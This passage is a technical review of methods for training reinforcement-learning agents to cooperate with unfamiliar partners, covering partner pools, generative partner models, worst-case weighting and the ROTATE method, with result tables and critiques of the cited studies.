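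CoMeDi, by Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, adds a third term to discourage this:

$$J(i,i)-\alpha\,J(i,j)+\beta\,J_{\text{mixed}}(i)$$

In mixed play, the game starts from a situation reached either in self-play or with another partner, and partner i then continues with a copy of itself. A partner that sabotages the game when the situation suggests it is playing with a stranger now lowers its own score. In a user study in Coordination Ring, CoMeDi was the only method whose teams scored above 3.25, the average for people playing with an expert human (p = 0.045).

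Chaudhary and colleagues object that the second term still rewards uncooperative behaviour, no matter how large the third term is. ROTATE, covered in a later section, uses a different remedy.

### A generative model in place of a list

Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation (GAMMA) replaces the list of partners with a neural network that can generate new ones. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) trains a variational autoencoder on 100,000 recorded games between members of an existing pool. The encoder condenses a player's behaviour in a game into 16 numbers, z. The decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. A penalty during training keeps the values of z close to a standard normal distribution, 𝒩(0, I), so that random draws from it give plausible players.

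The ego agent then trains with a newly drawn partner in every episode:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[J(\theta,z)\big]$$

This is still an average, but over a continuous range of partners that includes blends of the originals. The weights now depend on how the autoencoder arranges behaviour in its 16 numbers. Researchers can also shift the weights deliberately. In the human-adaptive version, Liang and colleagues encoded a few dozen human games, centred the draws on the average z of those games, and adjusted the decoder to fit them better.

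They tested nine agents with 80 people, in Counter Circuit and in a similar kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table gives average team scores for agents trained directly on each source of partners and for agents trained through GAMMA.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Tomato kitchen, direct | Tomato kitchen, GAMMA |
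|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP pool | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP pool | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP pool and human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

GAMMA raised seven of the eight scores that have a direct counterpart, six of them significantly. The human-adaptive version in the last row did best in both kitchens. The paper's text gives this version's lead over the strongest competing method as 60% and 43%, but the leads calculated from the scores are about 20% and 9%, and the second is not statistically significant.

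A generative model that blends the partners in a pool cannot add a strategy that none of them use. In the tomato kitchen, CoMeDi's partners all cooked with onions and never used tomatoes. Neither the agent trained directly on this pool nor the one trained through GAMMA learned to use tomatoes, and both did badly with people.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to how CoMeDi builds its pool. An onion cook and a tomato cook can together spoil a pot beyond repair, and CoMeDi's training discourages having both in one pool. The mixed-play term is probably responsible, because a partner that has to continue from a spoiled pot can no longer score. If so, this term, which is meant to prevent sabotage, also removed a legitimate strategy.

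GAMMA doesn't always do better than a plain pool either. In tests with artificial partners, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) found that an ordinary best response to the pool beat GAMMA in Forced Coordination.

FCP's low scores in the table are puzzling, because Strouse and colleagues found that FCP did better with people than an agent trained on human data, and here it did much worse. The versions differed in many ways. For example, Liang and colleagues used 24 pool policies instead of 96 and trained the agent for 100 million steps instead of a billion. Pool size alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because in the original experiments an agent trained with a pool of 24 still scored 9.1 soups with the imitator, against 10.6 with the full pool. Training details clearly matter a great deal. Yu and colleagues' own version of FCP scored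 about 95 with an imitator in Counter Circuit, where the best published result had been about 55. A later section compares some of these methods under equal compute.

### Newer results with people

Chaudhary and colleagues' method, GOAT, keeps GAMMA's generative model but replaces random sampling of partners with a second network that searches for values of z that maximise the agent's regret. Regret is estimated as the partner's return with a copy of itself minus its return with the agent. The generative model stays frozen, so this search cannot train partners to sabotage. In tests with 40 people, GOAT scored about the same as GAMMA and MEP in Counter Circuit and 38% higher than GAMMA in the tomato kitchen.

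The size of that lead is more informative than its reported significance. Some published p-values are as low as 10⁻¹⁸¹, which is implausible for a study in which 40 people played one round with each agent. The tests may have treated repeated measurements from the same game as independent.

Two other studies give reason to doubt that the pool is the right place to add variety. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent without a pool, by self-play in a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens. They then tested it with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens left out of its training. It scored significantly higher than FCP, even though FCP had trained in the test kitchens. Presumably a convention tied to one floor plan is of no use in the next kitchen, so the agent has to learn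 habits that work more generally, such as staying out of the way. It collided with people less often than any other agent.

The highest score went to E3T, a form of self-play that makes one partner's actions partly random and trains a network to predict the other player's actions. Participants nevertheless rated E3T as a less pleasant partner than Jha and colleagues' agent. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent lost points by adapting to people whose strategies were poor.

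Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined both kinds of variety. They trained six partners by self-play across many kitchens and kept copies of each from early, middle and late in training. They then trained an ego agent with this pool, also across many kitchens. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen, the ego agent scored higher than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and the agent trained without a pool. Participants also found it the most adaptable.

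Its partners had an average diversity of 0.30 across the five original kitchens by the divergence measure above, against 0.31 for FCP's pool, 0.34 for MEP's and 0.43 for CoMeDi's. More diversity of this kind evidently doesn't guarantee a better agent. But the new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, and removing this part lowered its scores with unfamiliar artificial partners, so the human study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pool.

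The same paper gives clearer evidence for using a pool in a simpler game, where two agents must meet at one of two goals. With unfamiliar partners and new goal positions, agents trained by self-play across many environments scored about half as much as agents trained with the combined method. Training in varied environments had not stopped the self-play agents from settling on conventions.

Many design choices in this field still rest on tests with artificial partners, and it is uncertain how well these tests predict results with people. In Strouse and colleagues' experiments, FCP came first with both artificial partners and people. But in Counter Circuit, Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between HSP and MEP when the partners were models imitating humans, while HSP did significantly better with real people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time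 Partitioned Control* proposes a human study to check whether the two kinds of test rank agents in the same order.

People also learn as they play, which a fixed pool cannot reproduce. About half of the participants in the GAMMA study called themselves Overcooked novices, and scores rose over the session. Some of an agent's apparent skill with strangers may therefore come from people getting used to the agent.

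## Equal weights against worst-case weights: the prisoner's dilemma and a cooking game

Unlike most of the methods in the previous section, which changed who is in the pool, Villin and colleagues keep the same pool and change the weights. They argue against equal weights because a policy trained on fixed proportions of co-players is guaranteed to be optimal only for those proportions. The agent may do much worse if it later meets the same co-players in a different mix, and the mix is usually unknown in advance. They therefore train the agent for the worst mix it could meet.

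### Choosing the weights against the agent

Let q_k be the weight of co-player k, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let J(π, k) again be the return of policy π with co-player k. Villin and colleagues treat training as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary adversary picks the weights. In the maximin-return game, the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{q}\;\sum_{k}q_k\,J(\pi,k)$$

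For any policy, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the co-player with which the policy earns its lowest return. The inner minimum is therefore the policy's worst-case return, and the solution is a policy that maximizes it. Whatever mix of these co-players the agent meets later, its average return cannot fall below that maximum.

The minimax-regret game replaces return with regret, where M_k is the best return anyone can get with co-player k:

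$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{k}q_k\,\big[M_k-J(\pi,k)\big]$$

Its solution has the smallest possible worst-case regret. An earlier example with ten co-players showed that these two criteria and the plain average can each select a different policy.

Villin and colleagues argue that both games have a value, meaning it doesn't matter whether the agent or the adversary commits first. This result is relevant because the real mix of co-players doesn't depend on the agent's policy, and the agent doesn't know the mix. Their proof treats a randomised policy as a random choice among deterministic policies. The average return is then linear in the probabilities of that choice and linear in the weights, so the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games applies.

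The proof has a gap, because the pool also includes a copy of the ego agent, and the return with a copy is not linear in this way. An agent that always follows the same convention succeeds with its copy every time, but one that tosses a coin between two conventions succeeds only half the time. The order of commitment can therefore matter. The guarantee about worst-case return doesn't depend on the proof, since it follows from the definition.

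The algorithm has to adjust the policy and the weights together. If it found the worst weights first and then trained a best response to them, that response might be easy to exploit, as always playing Rock was in rock-paper-scissors.

### How the algorithm moves the weights

Training starts from equal weights and alternates between two updates. First, the agent takes a small step that improves its weighted average return. Then the algorithm subtracts a small multiple of each co-player's current return from that co-player's weight or, in the regret version, adds a small multiple of the regret. It then shifts all the weights by the same amount so that they add up to 1 again, with none below zero.

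Suppose there are three co-players with equal weights, and the multiple is 0.05. One update changes the weights as follows.

| Co-player | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret | New weight, maximin return | New weight, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The maximin version moves weight to C, with whom nobody can do better, while the regret version moves it to B, with whom the agent can still improve. The agent's update is the same in both versions because, for fixed weights, the policy that maximizes average return also minimizes average regret.

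### Three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on a three-round prisoner's dilemma, which is small enough for exact calculation. In each round, a player gets 4 points if the other cooperates, plus 1 point for defecting. A player who cooperates therefore always gives up a point in that round, and can gain from it only by making the other player cooperate later.

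The pool has nine policies. One always cooperates, one always defects and one acts at random. Two play tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last move, and two do the opposite of the agent's last move. In each of these pairs, one policy opens by cooperating and the other by defecting. Of the last two policies, one cooperates until the agent defects, and the other defects until the agent cooperates. For the test, the researchers sampled 512 policies near these nine, within the distance of 0.5 described earlier.

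| Training weights | Average return, pool | Worst return, pool | Worst regret, pool | Average return, new | Worst return, new | Worst regret, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Maximin return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |

Against the pool, each method scores best on the measure it optimises, as expected with exact calculations. The uniform agent's policy is close to cooperating until the other player defects. Its worst return is 2, against the player who always defects, because such a policy earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other two.

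The maximin agent mostly defects. Nobody can earn more than 3 points against a player who always defects, so no policy can have a worst return above 3. Defecting in every round earns at least 3 against anyone, so it reaches this ceiling. But the adversary then keeps the weight on the player who always defects, and the agent stops meeting cooperators in training. Its score no longer depends on how it responds to cooperation, and Villin and colleagues found that it had not learned how to respond. Against the tit-for-tat player who opens by cooperating, constant defection earns 7 points, while cooperating twice and then defecting earns 13.

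The regret of 9 comes from the game against a copy. Two copies that defect throughout earn 3 points each, and two that cooperated would earn 12. In this set-up, every policy with a worst return of 3 has a regret of 9. To earn 3 points against the pure defector, a policy must defect for as long as the other player does, so two copies of it both open with defection and never stop. Villin and colleagues' suggestion that some other policy could have the same worst return and a lower worst regret therefore can't be right here. An agent that moves at random has a worst regret of only 5.50.

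The pure defector matters much less under minimax regret, because even an agent that always cooperates has a regret of only 3 with it. The minimax-regret agent seems to hedge. If the pure defector is its worst co-player, a return of 2.26 means it cooperates about 0.74 times on average over the three rounds. Its average return is 0.31 points lower than the uniform agent's, but its worst regret is 1.18 lower, which seems worthwhile.

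The maximin agent has the highest average return with the new co-players, even though it wasn't trained to maximise average return. The way the researchers made these co-players probably helped it. A policy that always makes the same move in a given situation can only change by becoming more random, so most of the new co-players respond less reliably to the agent's behaviour than the originals did. Cooperating increases the agent's return only if the other player responds to it. A different kind of new co-player, such as a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, might have reversed the ranking.

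### The cooking game

The second experiment used a version of Overcooked with tomato soup, in which each cook sees only the area around it. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners with different preferences, such as the weight they gave the other cook's reward. For testing, they trained another ten the same way from a different random seed. They also tested the agents with partners from Melting Pot, a public suite of multi-agent games. Each agent was a recurrent network trained for 40 million steps. The table gives average scores over two kitchens and three training runs, with 20 points for each soup.

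| Training weights | Average, pool | Worst, pool | Average, new partners | Worst, new partners | Average, Melting Pot | Worst, Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
| Maximin return | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |

Here the maximin agent did best throughout, including on the training average, which is close to what the uniform agent was trained to maximise. This could not happen with exact optimisation, because no policy can beat the one that maximises the average on that same average. The maximin agent averaged 266.9, so the uniform agent finished at least 57 points below the best possible average. The gap therefore reflects how well the agents learned, and is weak evidence about which objective is better.

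Three runs is a small sample. The difference on the training average is about 2.3 standard errors, and the difference in the worst score with new partners is about 3.6. All the runs also used the same two sets of partners, so the standard errors don't include the variation from drawing a different pool.

Villin and colleagues suggest that the moving weights act as a curriculum, pushing the agent to explore new behaviour and making learning smoother. Their learning curves partly support this. In one of the two kitchens, the uniform agent's worst score stayed near zero throughout, so there was at least one partner with whom it never learned to deliver soup. Until an agent delivers a soup with such a partner, the reward gives it little guidance on how to do so. Equal weights give that partner a small, fixed share of the games, while the maximin algorithm keeps raising the share until the score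 improves.

This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier AlphaStar experiment, in which an agent trained against prioritised past opponents became stronger than one trained against uniformly drawn ones. But the cooking experiment doesn't show whether the benefit came from extra practice with difficult partners or from any change in the weights. A run that used maximin weights at first and equal weights at the end would help to test this. If the curriculum explanation is right, such a run should match or beat the maximin agent on average return, and worst-case weights would be useful in training even for someone who cares only about that average.

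The conditions also suited the maximin method. The agent eventually scored well with every partner in the pool, so the pool contained no partner like the pure defector, with whom a low score is unavoidable. The researchers also drew a partner at random 5% of the time, regardless of the weights, so the agent kept training at least occasionally with all of them.

#### Milder weights and the limits of the pool

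Researchers can favour difficult partners without solving a full maximin game. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the MEP method from the previous section, and their version ranks the partners by the agent's current return. With n partners, the one with the lowest return gets rank n, the one with the highest gets rank 1, and the probability of drawing partner i is

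$$\Pr(i)=\frac{\text{rank}_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\text{rank}_j^{\,\beta}}$$

At β = 0, partners are sampled uniformly, and larger values make the difficult ones more likely to be chosen. With five partners and β = 1, the most difficult partner plays a third of the games and the easiest plays a fifteenth. Zhao and colleagues worry that an agent trained on the plain average will exploit the easy partners and neglect the rest. In their Overcooked tests with a model that imitates human play, prioritised sampling was necessary for the best results.

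However, weights can't make up for behaviour that the pool lacks. *PopGen*, which has a language model write the partners' policies as computer code, states the uniform-pool objective but trains with MEP's ranking rule. One of its experiments kept the pool at eight partners but varied how many were distinct, filling the remaining places with copies. With only one or two distinct partners, every agent scored about zero with at least one held-out partner in Overcooked. With three or more, the worst score rose substantially, and its highest average was 39. The paper's comparison with other methods supports the same conclusion. MEP's agent, which also used prioritised sampling, had a worst score of 2.3 in Overcooked, barely above the FCP agent's zero, and did slightly worse than FCP on this measure in two of the other three games.

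*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) deliberately keeps equal weights. It acknowledges that priority weights can make an agent more robust, but objects that they add another design choice, which could bring extra knowledge into a comparison between methods. This is a good reason to use equal weights in an experiment that doesn't study weighting, but a weaker one for an agent that people will rely on, because equal weights are also a choice, as the duplicates in earlier pools showed.

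### Where worst-case weights go wrong

Villin and colleagues recognise that the adversary in the maximin game can put all the weight on a co-player with whom every policy earns the same low return, so that the agent learns nothing. They therefore assume that with every co-player, some policies do better than others. This assumption is too weak to prevent the problem. The pure defector satisfies it, since an agent can earn anything from 0 to 3 points against a defector, yet the adversary still put the weight there. The problem depends on whether the best possible return with a co-player is low compared with the returns available with other co-players.

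Pools that deliberately include unskilled partners are especially vulnerable to this. Zhao and colleagues trained five partners and included a beginner, a middle and a final version of each, for 15 in total. In Forced Coordination, where no player can deliver soup alone, the five beginners could easily occupy the top five ranks throughout training. At β = 1 they would then account for 54% of the games. Ranking at least limits their share, since a full maximin adversary could give them every game.

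#### Estimating what was possible

Minimax regret avoids this problem because regret with a hopeless partner is zero, but it requires an estimate of the best possible return with each co-player. In the cooking game, Villin and colleagues trained a separate agent for 10 million steps to get each estimate. For ten partners, that comes to 100 million steps, two and a half times as many as they used to train the ego agent.

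The estimates can also be too low, which misdirects training. Suppose the best possible score with some partner is 300, but the agent meant to find it reached only 150. If the ego agent scores 140, its measured regret is 10 and its true regret is 160. The algorithm then moves weight away from the partner with whom the agent has most to learn. The estimates are likely to be worst for partners who are hard to learn with, since the agents that produce the estimates face the same difficulty. Villin and colleagues suggest that poor estimates may be why minimax regret did worse than maximin return in the cooking game.

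If the environment varies as well as the co-player, regret depends on the combination of the two. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives an example in which separately choosing the highest-regret environment and the highest-regret co-player produces a pair with regret 0.4, although another pair has regret 0.6. The thesis's method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps a separate list of high-regret environments for each co-player.

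#### Conflicts that no policy can resolve

A problem remains even with perfect estimates. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes it for agents that learn to solve mazes. Two of the mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent gains 1 point for finding the goal and loses 1 for going the wrong way. It can do no better than guess, so it averages 0 points and has a regret of 1 in each maze. The other mazes are ordinary ones where finding the goal gives 0.9 points, so regret there is never above 0.9. A minimax-regret adversary therefore ends up choosing only the two identical-looking mazes, and the agent stops improving on the others, even though it could learn to solve all of them.

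Two co-players who require opposite first moves, like those in the ten-round matching game, can cause the same problem. The adversary may keep choosing this pair while the agent neglects partners it could learn to work with. The minimax criterion does not penalize this, since it ranks all policies with the same worst-case regret equally.

Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in stages. Their method first finds a minimax-regret policy and fixes its behaviour in every history that can occur in the cases the adversary chose. It then solves the minimax-regret game again for the remaining cases, changing only what the agent does in other histories, and repeats this until it has covered every case. They prove that the overall worst regret stays at its minimum and that no stage raises the largest regret among the cases still to be covered. The same idea would help the maximin agent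 in the prisoner's dilemma, which could keep defecting as long as the other player defects and separately learn what to do once the other player cooperates. Covering every case is impractical when there are very many, but a pool of ten or a hundred co-players is small by comparison.

### Worst cases within a rough prior

Full minimax regret gives a co-player that the agent will almost never meet the same importance as one it will meet every day. Aggarwal and How (2026), in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, look for a compromise in games where an opponent has a hidden type. Their method takes a rough estimate of how common each type is and a threshold δ. Any group of types whose combined probability is at most δ in the estimate must also have a combined weight of at most δ in the adversary's weights. The adversary can choose any weights within these limits, and the agent minimises its worst expected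 regret over them.

They illustrate the difference with a small game in which three types have estimated probabilities of 25%, 70% and 5%. Full minimax regret plays an action suited only to the rarest type 39% of the time, although that action is disastrous against the other two. With δ at 15%, the compromise never plays it.

They also trained agents to play capture the flag on a graph. Three blue agents must find and capture a flag that is on the left, on the right or in the middle, while two red agents know where it is and defend it. The rough estimate gave the left flag a probability of 10%, the right 35% and the middle 55%. At δ = 15%, the adversary could give the left flag at most 15%, but could divide the rest freely between the other two. Blue earned 1 point for a capture and lost 1 for running out of time.

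The researchers trained the blue team with four methods against each of three fixed red strategies, and repeated the comparison 24 times. In each repetition, all four methods started from the same network and random seed. The main measure was the worst expected regret over the flag probabilities that the threshold allows.

| Compromise compared with | Red strategy 1 | Red strategy 2 | Red strategy 3 |
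|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed estimated probabilities | −0.183 | −0.146 | −0.155 |
| Full minimax regret | −0.628 | −0.039 (unclear) | −0.059 |
| Maximin return, same limits | +0.013 (unclear) | +0.033 (unclear) | +0.005 (unclear) |

Negative numbers favour the compromise, and "unclear" means the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The first row is closest to this section's main comparison, because an agent trained on fixed probabilities maximises an ordinary weighted average. Giving up the fixed weights lowered the worst regret by 0.15 to 0.18, equivalent to capturing the flag about 7 to 9 percentage points more often, with no clear change in average return. This is better evidence than the cooking game provides because it comes from 24 paired runs.

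The large difference from full minimax regret in the second row arose, at least in the run that the paper examines in detail, because the unrestricted adversary chose the left flag for most of training, which gave the blue team little practice with the two likelier locations. The measure also favours the compromise here because it excludes mixes in which the left flag is common, and full minimax regret trains the team for those mixes.

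The third row does not show whether regret is better than return when both have the same limits. Aggarwal and How noticed that in one run on this map, both kinds of adversary had concentrated on the right flag, so the two methods had trained on similar games. They built a second map where the middle flag was hard for any team to capture and the right flag was easy. The regret-based adversary now favoured the right flag, where a failure wasted a good opportunity, and the return-based one favoured the middle. Against the one red strategy they tested there, the regret-based team's worst regret was 0.065 lower and its average return was 0.026 higher, while the return-based team's worst-case return was 0.044 higher.

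## A pool that grows where the agent fails: ROTATE

Reweighting a pool cannot prepare an agent for behaviour that no member of the pool shows. ROTATE, a method for cooperative games, keeps the equal weights and adds to the pool during training. Wang and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Freeze the ego agent. Train a new teammate from scratch to maximise the ego agent's regret. Alongside it, train a partner to be the teammate's best response, since regret can't be estimated without one.
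2. Freeze the new teammate and add it to the pool, which the authors call the population buffer.
3. Train the ego agent with teammates drawn uniformly from the whole buffer.

In three of the Overcooked kitchens, training consists of 20 such rounds. Each round trains the new teammate for 16 million time steps and the ego agent for 6 million, so most of the training goes into making the pool.

Within each round, the ego agent maximises the uniform-pool objective, but over the whole run it trains far more with early teammates than with late ones. The first teammate is alone in the buffer in round 1, then gets half the games in round 2, a third in round 3, and so on, for a total of about 21.6 million steps. The last teammate gets a twentieth of one round, or 300,000 steps.

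### How regret produces saboteurs

A teammate can raise the ego agent's regret by following a good convention that the agent doesn't know, and training with such a teammate is useful. But a teammate can also raise regret by sabotaging the game whenever it detects that its partner is the ego agent.

Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with a five-round game in which both players choose H, T or S (for sabotage) and receive the same payoff:

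| Choices in a round | Points for each player | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose H, or both choose T | 1 | Play continues |
| One chooses H and the other T | 0 | Play continues |
| At least one chooses S | −1 | The game ends at once |

A teammate trained on plain regret chose S with near certainty in more than a third of the 341 situations where the game can continue, while ROTATE's teammate almost never did.

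A worked example shows why. Suppose the ego agent opens with T and then copies the teammate's previous move, and rewards are not discounted.

| Teammate | Return with its best response | Return with the ego agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays H | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Alternates, starting with H | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Plays H, but S once its partner has played T | 5 | −1 | 6 |

The alternating teammate exposes a weakness the agent could fix by recognising the pattern and matching it. The saboteur has the highest regret, but all the agent can learn from it is to open with H, because nothing it does after opening with T can improve the result. If the pool also contained a saboteur that required the agent to open with T, learning to open with H would not help.

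### Requiring competence

An obvious remedy is to reward the teammate for being able to play well with somebody. Let ρ be the teammate's policy, M_ρ the return of its best response, and J(θ, ρ) the ego agent's return with it. The teammate then maximises

$$\big[M_\rho-J(\theta,\rho)\big]+\lambda M_\rho$$

where λ sets how much competence counts. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 says that any teammate that maximises this satisfies

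$$M_\rho\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda R_{\max}+R_{\min}}{\lambda+1}$$

Here R_max is the most that any teammate can earn with its best response, and R_min is the least that the ego agent can earn with any teammate. Regret is never negative, so a teammate with M_ρ = R_max scores at least λR_max. The maximising teammate scores at least as much, so (1 + λ)M_ρ − J(θ, ρ) ≥ λR_max. Since J(θ, ρ) is at least R_min, the bound follows.

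In the sabotage game, R_max is 5 and R_min is −1. With λ = 5, the theorem guarantees that the teammate can earn at least 4 points with its best response. The saboteur meets this guarantee because it earns 5. It gets the same competence bonus as the alternating teammate and still scores one point higher, whatever λ is. In the experiment, teammates trained this way with λ = 5 still chose S with an average probability of 0.21.

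The theorem fails to prevent sabotage because it covers only play from the start of the game, and a best response never triggers the sabotage. ROTATE therefore also measures regret and competence from situations that arise during play:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim E}\big[\text{regret}(s)+\lambda_1 M(s)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\big[\text{regret}(s)+\lambda_2 M(s)\big]$$

E is the distribution of situations the teammate reaches when paired with the ego agent, and B is the distribution of situations it reaches when paired with its best response. M(s) is the most any partner could still earn with this teammate from situation s, and regret(s) is how far the ego agent would fall short of M(s). Estimating these terms requires either restarting the game from a stored situation or swapping partners mid-episode.

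Once the saboteur has seen a T, even a perfect partner can earn only −1, so regret from that point is zero and the competence term is low. If every visited situation counts equally, the saboteur scores 4.2 + 2λ₁ + 3λ₂ and the alternating teammate scores 6 + 3λ₁ + 3λ₂. The alternating teammate now scores higher for any weights.

Some sabotage can still increase a teammate's score. For example, a teammate might alternate but play S in the last round if the players failed to match in the fourth. It scores 7.4 + 2.6λ₁ + 3λ₂, which beats plain alternation unless λ₁ is above 3.5. λ₂ makes no difference to this comparison because the teammate never reaches the sabotaged situation with its best response. Wang and colleagues also found λ₁ more effective in their experiment. Setting λ₁ to 3 and λ₂ to 0 eliminated sabotage, while setting λ₁ to 0 and λ₂ to 5 left an average sabotage probability of 0.08.

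A second theorem gives a lower bound on a teammate's average competence over the situations met in training, so a teammate can satisfy the bound and still behave badly in a few of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why competence in these situations should help the ego agent learn.

The term for situations reached with the best response also discourages the handshakes described earlier, arbitrary opening signals without which a partner refuses to cooperate. When the ego agent takes over in the middle of a game, the best response has already given the signal, so a teammate that relies on it produces no regret there. To check for handshakes, Wang and colleagues replaced some of the best responses' actions with random ones. In Counter Circuit, the average return fell gradually, from 140.6 with no random actions to 136.0 with 20% and 102.3 with 50%. If the teammates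 had depended on a handshake, the return should have dropped sharply.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) uses the term "self-sabotage" for the same problem, in which an agent's training objective makes it act against its own interest in the game. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the paper addresses this by requiring each teammate to be a best response to some partner. The saboteur in the example meets that requirement, because it plays perfectly with a partner that always chooses H.

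Excluding sabotage may also exclude behaviour that an agent will meet in practice. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. A designer might want this for safety, and the ego agent would then need to learn to keep its distance. Wang and colleagues define sabotage by what the training objective encourages, because one can't tell from the behaviour alone why a partner acts that way.

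### The case for uniform draws

ROTATE looks for the agent's weaknesses, but it doesn't draw difficult teammates more often. Wang and colleagues argue that some regret cannot be reduced, and that drawing the worst-case teammates more often would concentrate training on the ones that cause it. They cite Beukman and colleagues, whose adversary kept choosing two mazes that the agent couldn't tell apart.

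Their game from earlier, in which two agents must fetch different objects, illustrates the problem. Suppose success is worth 1 point, one teammate always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. If the ego agent takes the first object with probability p, its regret is p with one teammate and 1 − p with the other, so the larger regret is never below 0.5. In a buffer of 20 teammates, uniform draws give these two a tenth of the games. A worst-case sampler would give them nearly all the games once regret with every other teammate was below 0.5, and the agent would learn nothing more from these two.

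Wang and colleagues did not test this argument. They never ran ROTATE with worst-case draws, and they leave such samplers to future work. In the cooking experiment in the previous section, the agent trained with worst-case weights did better even on average return, which suggests the opposite.

They add that uniform draws still leave pressure on the agent, because the generator can produce another teammate with any convention the agent still can't handle. Extra copies would give that convention a larger share of the games, but they could also bring back the problem that uniform draws are meant to avoid. The generator searches for high regret whether or not the agent can reduce it, and both fetchers are perfectly competent, so it could keep adding copies of them until they filled much of the buffer. Uniform draws would slow this down, since each copy adds only one member to the pool.

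### Results with held-out teammates

Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE on the five original Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game on a 7-by-7 grid, where two agents must work together to lift each of three pieces of food. For each game, they built 9 to 13 held-out teammates, some trained by self-play, some trained by BRDiv and some written by hand. The main comparison used six training runs per method. All methods except FCP trained for the same total number of steps. FCP used a pool of about 110 policies, similar in size to the original FCP pool.

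Minimax Return, one of the competitors, uses the same loop as ROTATE but trains each teammate to minimise the ego agent's return. The table gives average returns, with the percentage of food collected for foraging. The last two columns show each agent's return with its worst held-out teammate, as a share of the best return any agent achieved with that teammate.

| Game | ROTATE | CoMeDi | FCP | Minimax Return | Worst case, ROTATE | Worst case, best competitor |
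|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 19.0 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 129.0 | 107.9 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 181.6 | 258.6 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 78.3 | 77.9 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 83.1 | 36.3 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

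ROTATE had the highest average in five of the six games, even counting three competitors that the table omits. The exception is Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup in its own half of the kitchen and shares only the pots. A hostile teammate can't stop the ego agent from working, so the agent learns to do the whole job alone, which is a good policy in that kitchen. Minimax Return did worst in foraging and Forced Coordination, where no agent can score alone.

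ROTATE's lead over CoMeDi is small in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. In both, the 95% interval for the probability that a random ROTATE run beats a random CoMeDi run with a random held-out teammate includes one half. The intervals are also computed for a fixed set of held-out teammates, so they don't show how much the results would change with a different set.

Pool size may explain part of ROTATE's advantage. ROTATE produced 20 or 30 teammates, while CoMeDi had 10 and BRDiv three or four. The compute ROTATE needs grows in proportion to pool size, while the compute the other two need grows with its square. To compare the objectives more directly, Wang and colleagues put CoMeDi's objective into ROTATE's loop. ROTATE's own objective did better in every game except Asymmetric Advantages.

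The evidence for measuring regret during play is weaker in these games than in the sabotage game. ROTATE beat a version trained on plain regret, measured from the start of the game, again in every game except Asymmetric Advantages. But adding the competence bonus to plain regret narrowed the gap in four of the six games. In these kitchens, the bonus may prevent most of the harm from sabotage without the more complicated objective.

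#### What the buffer contributes

In another version, Wang and colleagues removed the buffer, so the ego agent trained only with the newest teammate. It then did worse with held-out teammates in every game except Asymmetric Advantages. This fits what happens in competitive games, where agents that face only the latest opponent forget how to deal with earlier ones. The exception is unsurprising because an agent can work alone in Asymmetric Advantages, so it has few conventions to forget.

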